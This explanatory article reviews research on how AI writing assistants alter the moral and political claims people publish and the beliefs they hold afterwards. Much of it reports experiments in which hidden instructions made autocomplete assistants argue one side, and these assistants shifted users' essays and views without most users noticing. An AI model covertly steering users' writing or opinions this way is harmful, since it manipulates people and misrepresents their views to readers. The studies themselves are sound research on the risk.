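# How writing with AI changes the moral claims people publish under their own names

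## What can change in a moral claim when AI helps to write it?

An AI writing assistant completes, rewrites or drafts text that a person then presents as their own. These assistants run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and are now available in email programs and word processors as well as chat windows. Much of what people write with them is routine, but people also use them to express views about what is right, in opinion pieces, comments under news stories, speeches and ethical essays. Researchers in psychology and computer science have begun to test whether using an assistant changes what people claim in these texts.

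Suppose a woman who opposes the death penalty drafts a letter to her local newspaper: "I don't think the state should ever execute anyone. Courts make mistakes, and my faith teaches that nobody is beyond mercy." She asks an AI assistant for a better version and gets back: "Capital punishment is a demonstrably unequal policy that fails to deter crime, and lawmakers should reconsider its use."

Both versions argue against the death penalty, and she may well prefer the second, but her claim has changed in four ways. Her stance (the side a text takes and how strongly) has softened from "never" to "reconsider". The value framing (the values the text appeals to) has moved from faith and mercy to equal treatment. Expressed certainty (how sure the text makes its author sound) has risen from "I don't think" to "demonstrably", although she is no surer than before. Her supporting reasons have also changed,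 with deterrence replacing wrongful convictions. A study that measured only stance or only expressed certainty would have missed that her position got weaker while her tone got more confident.

Writing with AI can change the text, the author's own beliefs, and the reader's picture of the author. After signing a letter about deterrence, the woman may come to think that deterrence is what matters, and a survey separate from the letter could detect that attitude shift. She may also seem better educated or less warm to her readers. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, measured text and beliefs separately. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue one side. They then had 500 judges assess the opinions in the posts and surveyed the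 writers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied the reader's picture of the author. Their readers rated paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes, from political stance and confidence to income and age.

### Kinds of help

Asking for "help with a letter" can mean several quite different things, and they leave different amounts of the claim in the author's hands.

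Autocomplete offers a short continuation while the person is still typing, which they can accept, edit or ignore. Unlike the other kinds of help, it can make a suggestion before the author has finished the thought. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues in which writers pressed the tab key to accept suggested phrases of about 24 words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) lists GPT-based autocomplete, Grammarly and the assistants built into Google Docs and Microsoft Word among the tools of this kind that people now use every day.

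When AI rewrites a finished draft, the request may be as narrow as correcting the grammar or as broad as improving the whole piece. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, observed how people used an assistant for an essay, then tested five instructions based on those uses: revise generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar, finish an incomplete essay, and expand on the existing ideas. Some requests name a quality the text should have. Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2026), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, had GPT-4 make online comments "constructive", which they defined for the model as respectful, fact-based, balanced and thoughtful. Asking for balance can lead a model to soften a one-sided stance, so some of any change that follows is due to the request.

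An author can also give an assistant notes and ask for a draft. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, some drafts began from at least two bullet points of reasons, and others only from a number between 0 and 100 for how far the writer agreed with a proposition. The bullet points fix the stance and the main reasons, while the assistant chooses the wording, the degree of certainty and much of the value framing. The number fixes only the stance. A prompt such as "write a letter about the death penalty" leaves the stance to the assistant too.

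Finally, a person can ask for criticism or information and do all the writing themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 people an AI assistant for an essay on whether money leads to happiness. According to the participants' own reports and a check of the chat records, 28 of them used it to generate less than 40% of their text. Twelve of the 55 would not use it to generate any of the essay.

The assistant's habits probably matter more when the writer supplies less. Röttger and colleagues found the largest changes when the assistant had only a number to work from, but there were still changes when it had the writer's full paragraph.

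### Where an assistant's habits come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model continuing the sentence "The study found that" might give "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with smaller probabilities spread over thousands of other tokens. The model learns these probabilities by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web.

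A model trained this way will tend to reproduce the arguments about execution that were common in that text. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that predicting the next token favours common phrasings and viewpoints over rare ones. They add that the resulting viewpoints are not neutral, because English-speaking and better-off people wrote a disproportionate share of the text.

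Engineers call the model at this stage a base model. It continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which Barolo divides into two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. OpenAI used roughly 13,000 such examples for InstructGPT, an early assistant. In preference training, people compare several answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

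Post-training strongly affects a model's writing style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models continue the human-written openings of opinion pieces, news articles and three other kinds of text. Each pair consisted of a base model and the assistant made from it. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Detectors may simply be better at catching the chatbot prose they process most often, but the researchers also used a cruder test that measured how much of each continuation matched word sequences in a large body of text from before 2023. Human writing overlapped most, base models' writing less and assistants' writing least, although the gap was smaller for opinion pieces. *Benchmark of stylistic variation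 in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that the model closest to human style was a base model.

Human ratings produce this style partly because raters like what they recognise. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises research in which annotators preferred familiar text, which pushes a model towards a narrow range of safe answers. Reward models add further errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that certain surface features of style correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's, so the models were rewarding features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Leng and colleagues in which standard reward models gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence. Training an assistant on such scores pushes it towards words like "demonstrably" whether or not the evidence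 supports them.

There is mixed evidence for the common view, which Barolo repeats, that preference training amplifies an existing liberal lean in an assistant's opinions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to models at many points during post-training, and had GPT-4o class each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early, when the models were trained on example answers. A small Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations became far more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration (a rise of 0.38 in probability). The same model trained on a synthetic set of instructions became only slightly more likely to give a neutral answer, while the probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15. Preference training afterwards usually changed less, because the answers that raters chose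 and the ones they rejected tended to express much the same views. But the change was not always small. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.01 under one common method, by 0.20 under another and by 0.27 under a third.

Models can also pick up the mix of opinions in their training examples and exaggerate it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, collected survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They trained models on eleven mixtures, in which one group's answers made up anywhere from none to all of the examples. On questions the training had covered, the models favoured the more common side more strongly than the mixture did. For example, if 70% of the examples matched one group, the model would tend to side with that group more than 70% of the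 time. The effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model writing a letter has many more ways to lean or avoid leaning. Still, the two studies together suggest that example answers influence an assistant's default opinions more than raters do, while the raters' influence is clearer in its tone.

### Naming the values in a text

To tell whether a rewrite changed the value framing, researchers need a list of values and a way to find them in sentences. Several use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which identifies ten basic values that people in all cultures recognise. The values fall into four groups. Conservation covers security, tradition and conformity, which are about keeping things safe and as they are. Self-transcendence covers universalism, which includes tolerance and equality for everyone, and benevolence, which is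 care for the welfare of others. Openness to change covers self-direction and stimulation, and self-enhancement covers power and achievement. Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, is on the border between those last two groups.

In the letter about the death penalty, the argument from faith appeals to tradition, the argument from mercy appeals to benevolence, and the argument from equal treatment appeals to universalism. "Conservation" here is a term from psychology and does not name a political party. However, Shahid and colleagues write of "Conservative values", and in their study opponents of same-sex marriage appealed to tradition more often than supporters did.

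To count the values, the researchers had GPT-4 split each comment into segments and label the values in them. Two of the researchers then checked every label and corrected those they thought wrong. In one comment from an Indian participant, "It's their own choice" counted as self-direction, and a question about why society should interfere counted as universalism. The 234 comments people wrote in the first phase contained about five values each. The two researchers agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but some segments expressed two values, and the value a sentence appeals to may not be the one its author cares about most.

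### The own-words baseline

When a confident person writes a confident letter with AI, we can't tell from the letter alone whether the AI made it more confident. Every measurement therefore needs an own-words baseline, meaning what the same person, or a comparable one, writes without AI.

Röttger and colleagues directly compared what people wrote themselves with what they wrote with AI. Each writer composed a paragraph of at least 100 words, then received an AI version and edited it until it reflected their opinion. Readers rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing which was which. Because each writer contributed to both sets, differences between people cannot explain a gap in the ratings. A systematic gap counts as a distortion, meaning that the author comes across differently in AI-assisted text than in their own words.

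Even this baseline has weaknesses. The writers had worked out their views on paper before they saw any AI text, so the design may understate the effect on someone who starts with an assistant. People also often express their views badly, and about half the time when writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better. A distortion is therefore a departure from what someone wrote, and showing that it also departs from what they think requires separate evidence.

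Measuring the effect of AI editing requires a different comparison, because people also change their drafts when they revise without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

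Other experiments compare different people. If researchers assign the assistant at random, they can fairly compare the averages of two large groups, but they can't tell which individuals changed or whether the assistant mostly moved people who had no firm view. The first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 1,485 participants, compared people who wrote with a biased assistant with people who wrote alone. For the second, with 1,097 participants, Dolan reports that the team asked people for their opinions weeks beforehand, so that each person's earlier answer could serve as a baseline.

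The essay study on money and happiness randomly assigned 55 people to have access to an assistant and 45 to have none, but those with access chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion on the question may be more inclined to let the assistant write the essay, and might have written a noncommittal one anyway. Comparing the heavy users with the people who wrote alone therefore cannot separate the assistant's effect from differences between the people in the two groups.

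### Which topics count as moral

A claim is moral here when it concerns what people ought to do, what they may do to one another or what they owe each other. Much of the experimental evidence is about other kinds of claims. Jakesch and colleagues and *Reactive Writers* both used the question of whether social media is good for society. The first autocomplete experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues was about standardized tests in education. Self-driving cars are a matter of public policy, and whether money leads to happiness is closer to a question of fact, so a neutral essay may be a sensible answer to it. The 100 British political propositions in the study by Röttger and colleagues range from healthcare to civil liberties. Some of them are moral questions, but the main results cover the whole set.

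Fewer experiments use plainly moral topics. The second one by Williams-Ceci and colleagues had each participant write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the first two are fairly clearly moral topics. According to Scientific American, a participant asked whether the death penalty should be legal might see an AI suggestion arguing that it should not. Shahid and colleagues had people from India and the United States reply to hostile online threads about same-sex marriage and Islam.

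The boundary between moral and other topics is blurred, since an essay on standardized tests can depend on what is fair, and one on self-driving cars on whose lives to put at risk. But the difference affects how widely a finding applies. Findings about tone and certainty probably transfer fairly well across topics, because they reflect habits that appear in most of what an assistant writes. Findings about stance and belief are less safe to generalize. People may hold their views on execution more firmly than those on social media, which would make them harder to change. Developers may also have trained their assistants to be more guarded about execution, which could soften an essay's stance more than results from essays on self-driving cars would suggest.

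## Does a biased assistant change what its users write and believe?

In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues directly tested whether a writing assistant can change people's minds. They made GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, argue one side, gave it to some writers at random, and compared them with people who wrote alone. Several of the same researchers have since run two more experiments with newer models, on topics that include the death penalty. In all three experiments, people who used the assistant moved towards its side, both in what they wrote and in what they said they believed afterwards.

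### A post about social media

Jakesch and colleagues chose the question of whether social media is good for society because they wanted a topic that people could argue about without having entrenched views. Participants read a mock Reddit discussion and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. Of these, 507 wrote alone, 508 wrote with an assistant biased in favour of social media, and 491 wrote with one biased against it. Whenever a participant with an assistant paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant began to suggest how the text might continue. The participant could accept the suggestion one word at a time or ask for another.

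The researchers gave the assistant its opinion by placing a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling it to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. GPT-3 still tended to go along with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges reviewed a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of the complete sentences supported the assigned side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun.

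The judges also labelled the 9,223 sentences in the posts. People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, with 38% of their sentences arguing that it is bad for society and 28% that it is good. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation (a measure of how much the posts varied).

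Paid participants have a reason to accept suggestions that help them finish quickly, and haste seems to explain some of the effect. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But accepting suggestions also makes writing faster, so the quick group would include many heavy users of the assistant even if nobody was careless. Most people still did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

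In a survey after the writing task, 35% of people who had written alone said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. This shift was 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant produced one of 0.19 in the other direction. Both are less than half the size of the effect on the posts. A single survey question is a cruder measure than a whole post, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that the assistants changed people's posts more than their views, so readers who took a post as its author's considered view would have been somewhat misled.

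Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had believed beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. Even these recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used, so the experiment could not show how much any one person's opinion had changed.

### From testing in schools to the death penalty

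*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments on this question and several others.

In the experiment on standardized testing, the assistant ran on GPT-3.5 and argued in favour of tests. Participants wrote with the assistant, wrote alone, or read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. They then rated their opinion from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". Dolan reports that, on average, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone. This is almost a quarter of the distance from "not sure" to "yes", and it could reflect small shifts by many people or larger shifts by a few. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on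 Societal Issues*, reports that the essays shifted in the same direction as the survey answers.

The researchers included the list because a biased assistant also supplies information. If someone learns a good reason to support testing and changes their mind, the assistant has done little more than a newspaper article might. But the views of people who wrote with the assistant shifted more than those of people who read the list, so the arguments don't explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of it comes from people working the assistant's viewpoint into their own writing.

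The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because people may have paid more attention to the suggestions than to the list. The suggestions arrived one at a time and were fitted to the sentence the person was writing, whereas a list is easy to skim. Something similar happens when people talk to a chatbot. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed political opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

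The other experiment, which is more relevant to moral claims, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal or conservative side depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

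According to Dolan, people who used the assistant moved towards its side from the opinions they had given weeks earlier, while people who wrote alone did not move. This comparison does not rely on people remembering their earlier views. Scientific American reports that the shift appeared across the topics, so it is not confined to subjects like social media, on which many people have no settled opinion.

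### People who accepted no suggestions

About 30% of the people given an assistant in the testing experiment accepted none of its suggestions, so they could truthfully say that they had written every word themselves. According to Dolan, even these people's attitudes shifted.

This result is also harder to interpret than the main one. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions, and those who refused probably differed from the rest. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true for testing, those who refused would have started out more opposed to tests than the average person who wrote alone, and the comparison would understate the effect on them. But some people may have refused because they already had a good case for testing and needed no help, and the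 comparison would then exaggerate the effect.

Recording opinions beforehand allows a better test, because researchers can compare each person who refused the suggestions with that person's own earlier view. The experiment on the death penalty and other topics did this, but the experiment on testing did not. According to Scientific American, the shift across topics included people who used none of the suggested text, which makes it less likely that differences in who chose to refuse explain the whole result.

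In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found that how much AI text people accepted was unrelated to their later attitudes. Participants in their experiments wrote stories about how a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect their own lives, while an assistant suggested continuations. They accepted only 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions. They too chose how much to accept, so this correlation has the same weakness.

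A person can reject a suggestion and still use the idea in it. Someone who ignores a suggested sentence about cruel and unusual punishment may then write their own sentence about cruelty. *Reactive Writers* found that topics the assistant had suggested were more likely to appear in the social media essays, even after the researchers accounted for the text people had accepted directly. Counting the AI's words in an essay therefore tends to underestimate the AI's influence.

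### Did people notice, and did warnings help?

Most participants did not report any bias. In the social media experiment, 10% of the people the assistant agreed with said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second said it had inspired or changed their argument. In the 2026 experiments, Science News reports, roughly three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

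These answers probably overstate how unaware people were. Someone could find a suggestion "reasonable" while seeing that it wasn't "balanced." People may also not want to admit that a program influenced them. Even so, many participants evidently saw nothing to object to in an assistant instructed to argue one side.

In the experiment on the death penalty and other topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others about it immediately afterward. Neither message reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the messages to protect people, as similar warnings have done with misinformation.

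That may be too strong, because the experiment was not well suited to detecting a modest benefit. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth, discussed it with a version of ChatGPT that tried to correct it. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%.

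If a warning worked equally well against autocomplete, and the original shift was about half a point, the warning would reduce it by only about 0.14 of a point. Williams-Ceci and colleagues needed at least four groups to compare people who wrote alone, people with an unannounced biased assistant, and people given each of the two kinds of warning. With 1,097 participants, that leaves fewer than 300 people per group on average, too few to detect a difference that small reliably. The experiment is therefore good evidence that warnings do not remove the effect, but weak evidence that they do not reduce it.

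A warning might also work better in a conversation because the user can argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, whereas a user of autocomplete can only ignore the suggestion. What the warning says may matter as well. ChatGPT persuaded people less when the warning named the opposing party than when it mentioned only a general bias that developers try to correct. The warnings about the writing assistant may have been closer to the general kind, since Science News compares one of them to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. But even the partisan warning left most of the chatbot's effect in place.

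### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

People in experiments sometimes work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone who has just received ten suggestions in favour of standardized tests and then has to give an opinion on the tests might well guess the study's purpose.

The researchers took several precautions. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the main survey question immediately after the writing task. They also asked participants what they thought the study was about. Most said opinions on social media or how people use writing assistants, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues hid their main question among questions on unrelated topics. Asking for opinions weeks beforehand also made it harder for people to remember their first answer and adjust the second to match.

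The warnings also provide an indirect test of whether participants were playing along, because telling people that the assistant was biased made the purpose of the experiment easier to guess. If playing along explained most of the shift, participants who were warned should have either moved further than those who were not or made a show of resisting. The researchers saw no reduction in the shift.

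People may still have wanted to seem consistent. Someone who has just written that the death penalty is wrong may be reluctant to tick a box saying the opposite, whatever they privately think. Psychologists also give consistency as one reason that writing can change what people really believe, so it is hard to tell from a survey taken minutes later whether people have changed their minds or only want to match what they wrote. A survey taken months later would make this easier to tell, because the wish to match the essay should have faded by then.

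### How far the results apply to other assistants and topics

In all three experiments, the researchers told the assistant to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong bias to find out what was possible, and that most real assistants would have weaker and less consistent opinions. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary assistant does without such an instruction. They are most directly relevant to a company or government that controls a popular assistant and wants to promote a view. Doing so can take little effort, since two short hidden instructions were enough in the social media experiment.

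Naaman worries about the effect on elections. Science News quotes him as saying "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of one. The experiments do not support a claim that specific. They measured opinions on particular issues soon after people wrote about them, and a person can move half a point on fracking without changing their vote. The basic concern is still reasonable, because an effect too small to matter in one person may matter when millions use the same assistant.

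Ashkinaze and colleagues provide some evidence on which opinions are easiest to change. They compared people who wrote stories about a policy risk with people who used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing about a satellite cyberattack raised support for satellite security by 0.67 standard deviations. Writing about a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor, caused by cuts to training grants, raised support for science funding by only 0.10 standard deviations, an effect that could have been due to chance. Among people who already knew a fair amount about science funding, the effect was close to zero.

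The researchers suspect that opinions on science funding were more settled than opinions on satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and people's political ideology better predicted their views on it. The researchers also changed the survey questions between the two experiments, so the results are not strictly comparable.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that people's views shifted even on the death penalty, though they should shift less there than on fracking if settled opinions are harder to change. The assistant in the death penalty experiment supplied arguments, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' assistant added events and details to a story. Half a point may be the wrong estimate of how far an assistant would shift a moral conviction someone has held for years.

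### How long does the shift last?

A published letter stays under its author's name even if the author's opinion returns to normal the next week. For the author's own beliefs, it matters a great deal whether the shift in opinion lasts a day or a year. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary but did not test this. Dolan notes that the 2026 experiments also measured only short-term effects, and Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed people immediately after the task.

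The best evidence on how long an AI's influence on people's views lasts comes from studies in which people talked with a persuasive chatbot. Participants read the AI's arguments and replied to them, but did not write a text to put their name to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

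Much less of the effect remained in a study with a longer follow-up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the people whom the AI or human persuaders had tried to persuade rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The two studies used different models and issues, so their figures can't be read as a single decline over time, but most of the effect disappeared in both.

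The small effect that remained also suggests that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers. The 2026 study argues that people are unlikely to keep giving the answer they think researchers want for months after a conversation. This makes it more plausible that some of the change seen right after writing with an assistant is real too, although it can't show how much.

One small study of moral judgements found that a chatbot's influence did not fade over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. When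 the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four acts barely changed.

The study's design could have produced some of this change without any persuasion. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. But people who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The chatbot was therefore always pushing ratings in the direction they would have drifted anyway, and that drift would not fade after two weeks. The acts discussed with the other chatbot would not have shown this drift, because their average ratings were near the middle of the scale. Teng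 and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. But only 47 people returned for the follow-up, and only 26 were in the comparison that included strictness, so the much larger political studies are a better guide to how quickly such changes fade.

Opinions changed through writing could last longer than those changed by talking to a chatbot, because people may remember arguments they put into their own words. They could also fade faster, because a few autocomplete suggestions contain far less than a 14-minute conversation. Repetition may matter more than either of these factors. Participants in the writing experiments used a biased assistant once, but someone whose email program or word processor had the same bias would encounter it every working day, often before the previous day's effect had worn off.

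## Why do writers take on the assistant's ideas without noticing?

The experiments with biased assistants compared what people wrote and believed with and without help, whereas *Reactive Writers* examined what went on while people were writing. Its researchers interviewed 19 people from the US and the UK who had just written a post about social media with an assistant biased for or against it. Each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking whenever they paused, accepted a suggestion or rejected one. The researchers also reanalysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

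Researchers concluded that people who write with autocomplete spend much of their effort judging the assistant's ideas and less coming up with their own. They call this reactive writing.

### One writer's session

One participant, P7, planned to write that social media helps people with a shared interest find each other, and had hobbies and philosophical debates in mind. The paper doesn't give a full timeline for P7, but its quotations from P7 cover each stage of reactive writing.

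When one participant, P7, began to type, the assistant started suggesting similar text. It made suggestions whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, as people often do when working out what to say next. Another participant, a trained writer, described the effect, which the researchers call attention capture: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

P7 would not have written the suggested sentences, but accepted two of them because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say", even though both seemed rather generic.

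P7 accepted the assistant's claim that social media connects people all over the world, then wanted to explain how it does so and why P7 had "said" it. P7 did this by describing personal experiences, so the examples and the voice were P7's own even though the claim was not. In the older models of writing that the paper draws on, people search their memory first and then put what they find into words, whereas P7 searched for memories to fit a sentence that was already on the page.

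P7 also deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. But "social media is good for society" is at least as strong a claim, so readers of the edited sentence would not have known about P7's doubt.

### Why agreement is a weak filter

People agree with far more statements than they would choose to make. One participant, P15, meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another already shared the critical assistant's stance but said they would probably have given a different reason for it.

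The same thing could easily happen with a moral argument. The woman who opposes the death penalty on grounds of mercy and wrongful convictions may also believe that executions don't deter crime. If an assistant suggests a sentence about deterrence, she can accept it honestly, and her letter will then rest on a reason she would not have thought to give.

Polished prose made participants less careful. One thought the vocabulary showed that the assistant had researched the topic, and after about four sentences began pressing the tab key without reading to the end. Others said judging a sentence was less work than writing one.

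Suggestions also sometimes influenced writers who rejected them. Two participants who disagreed with their assistant wrote counterarguments to it, so it still affected what they wrote about. The trained writer resisted more successfully by typing too fast for suggestions to appear.

### What the session logs show

Of the 1,291 writers, 829 had an assistant. The researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or privacy. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays people wrote with it.

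The odds that a topic appeared in a writer's essay were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. For example, if 20% of people who saw no suggestion about loneliness wrote about it, about 50% of those who saw one would. When the researchers left out the text that people had accepted from the assistant, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. In the same example, that would be a rise from 20% to about 29%.

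These figures are correlations, and some of the influence probably ran from the writer to the assistant. The assistant continued whatever the person had already written, so someone who began by writing about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. The analysis recorded whether a topic appeared in the suggestions and in the essay, but not where it appeared first.

The comparison between groups is better evidence, because Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. So the assistants changed what people wrote about. It is less certain how much they changed the sentences people typed themselves.

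The logs also fit the idea that suggestions capture attention. On average, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers used the natural pauses of people writing alone to simulate when suggestions would have appeared to them, and estimated a total display time of 72 seconds. They attribute the difference to time spent reading and judging the suggestions.

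Autocomplete probably interrupts people whatever views its suggestions express, but it might influence writers' choice of topics much less if researchers had not deliberately made it one-sided.

### Why writers feel in control

Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One said they had moved away from their original neutral stance but were comfortable with that, since they could always take a sentence back. P7 denied being influenced at all, explaining that "I chose not to use some of its suggestions", but the suggestions P7 did accept could still have had an influence.

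These writers could reject any sentence, but they did not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. *Reactive Writers* compares this to the influence of news organisations, which may not change what people think about an issue but do affect which issues they think about. Personal examples probably add to the writers' sense of control. Someone who rereads a paragraph full of their own memories has little reason to suspect that its main claim came from the assistant.

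Some participants noticed the influence when they watched the replay. P15 said the suggestions had been about the harms of social media, and another participant recalled thinking less and less about its benefits. The interviewers had asked people to compare their sentences with the suggestions, which may have prompted these answers. Still, people seem able to recognise at least some of the influence when they see the suggestions beside their own text.

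### Why writing something can make a person believe it

Reactive writing explains how an idea gets into an essay, but not why the writer would then believe it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team's experiments were not designed to identify the cause, but named three possible explanations, which psychologists had developed decades before anyone wrote with a language model.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict, such as "I believe this" and "I just told someone the opposite". They can relieve it by changing the belief. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) expresses the amount of dissonance as a function of D/(D + C), where D is everything that conflicts with what the person said and C is everything that justifies having said it. A strong justification makes C larger and the fraction smaller, so the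 person feels less pressure to change their mind.

To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour on dull tasks, such as putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students later rated the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not been asked to lie, −0.05 among those paid $20 and +1.35 among those paid $1. The students paid $20 had a good excuse for lying, so they had less need to persuade themselves that the tasks had been fun.

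The researchers excluded eleven students, leaving only 20 in each group. Two of the eleven had taken the $1 but told the next participant that the tasks were boring. Excluding them may have made the effect of the small payment look somewhat larger than it was.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the same result without assuming that people feel any discomfort. *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (Greenwald, 1975) quotes Bem's central claim that people partly work out their own attitudes by observing what they do. When their inner feelings are weak or unclear, they are in much the same position as an outside observer. An observer who saw a student praise the tasks for $1 might conclude that the student had enjoyed them, but would not if the student had received $20. Similarly, someone with no firm view on voting rights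 for felons might reread their own essay and decide that they must be in favour.

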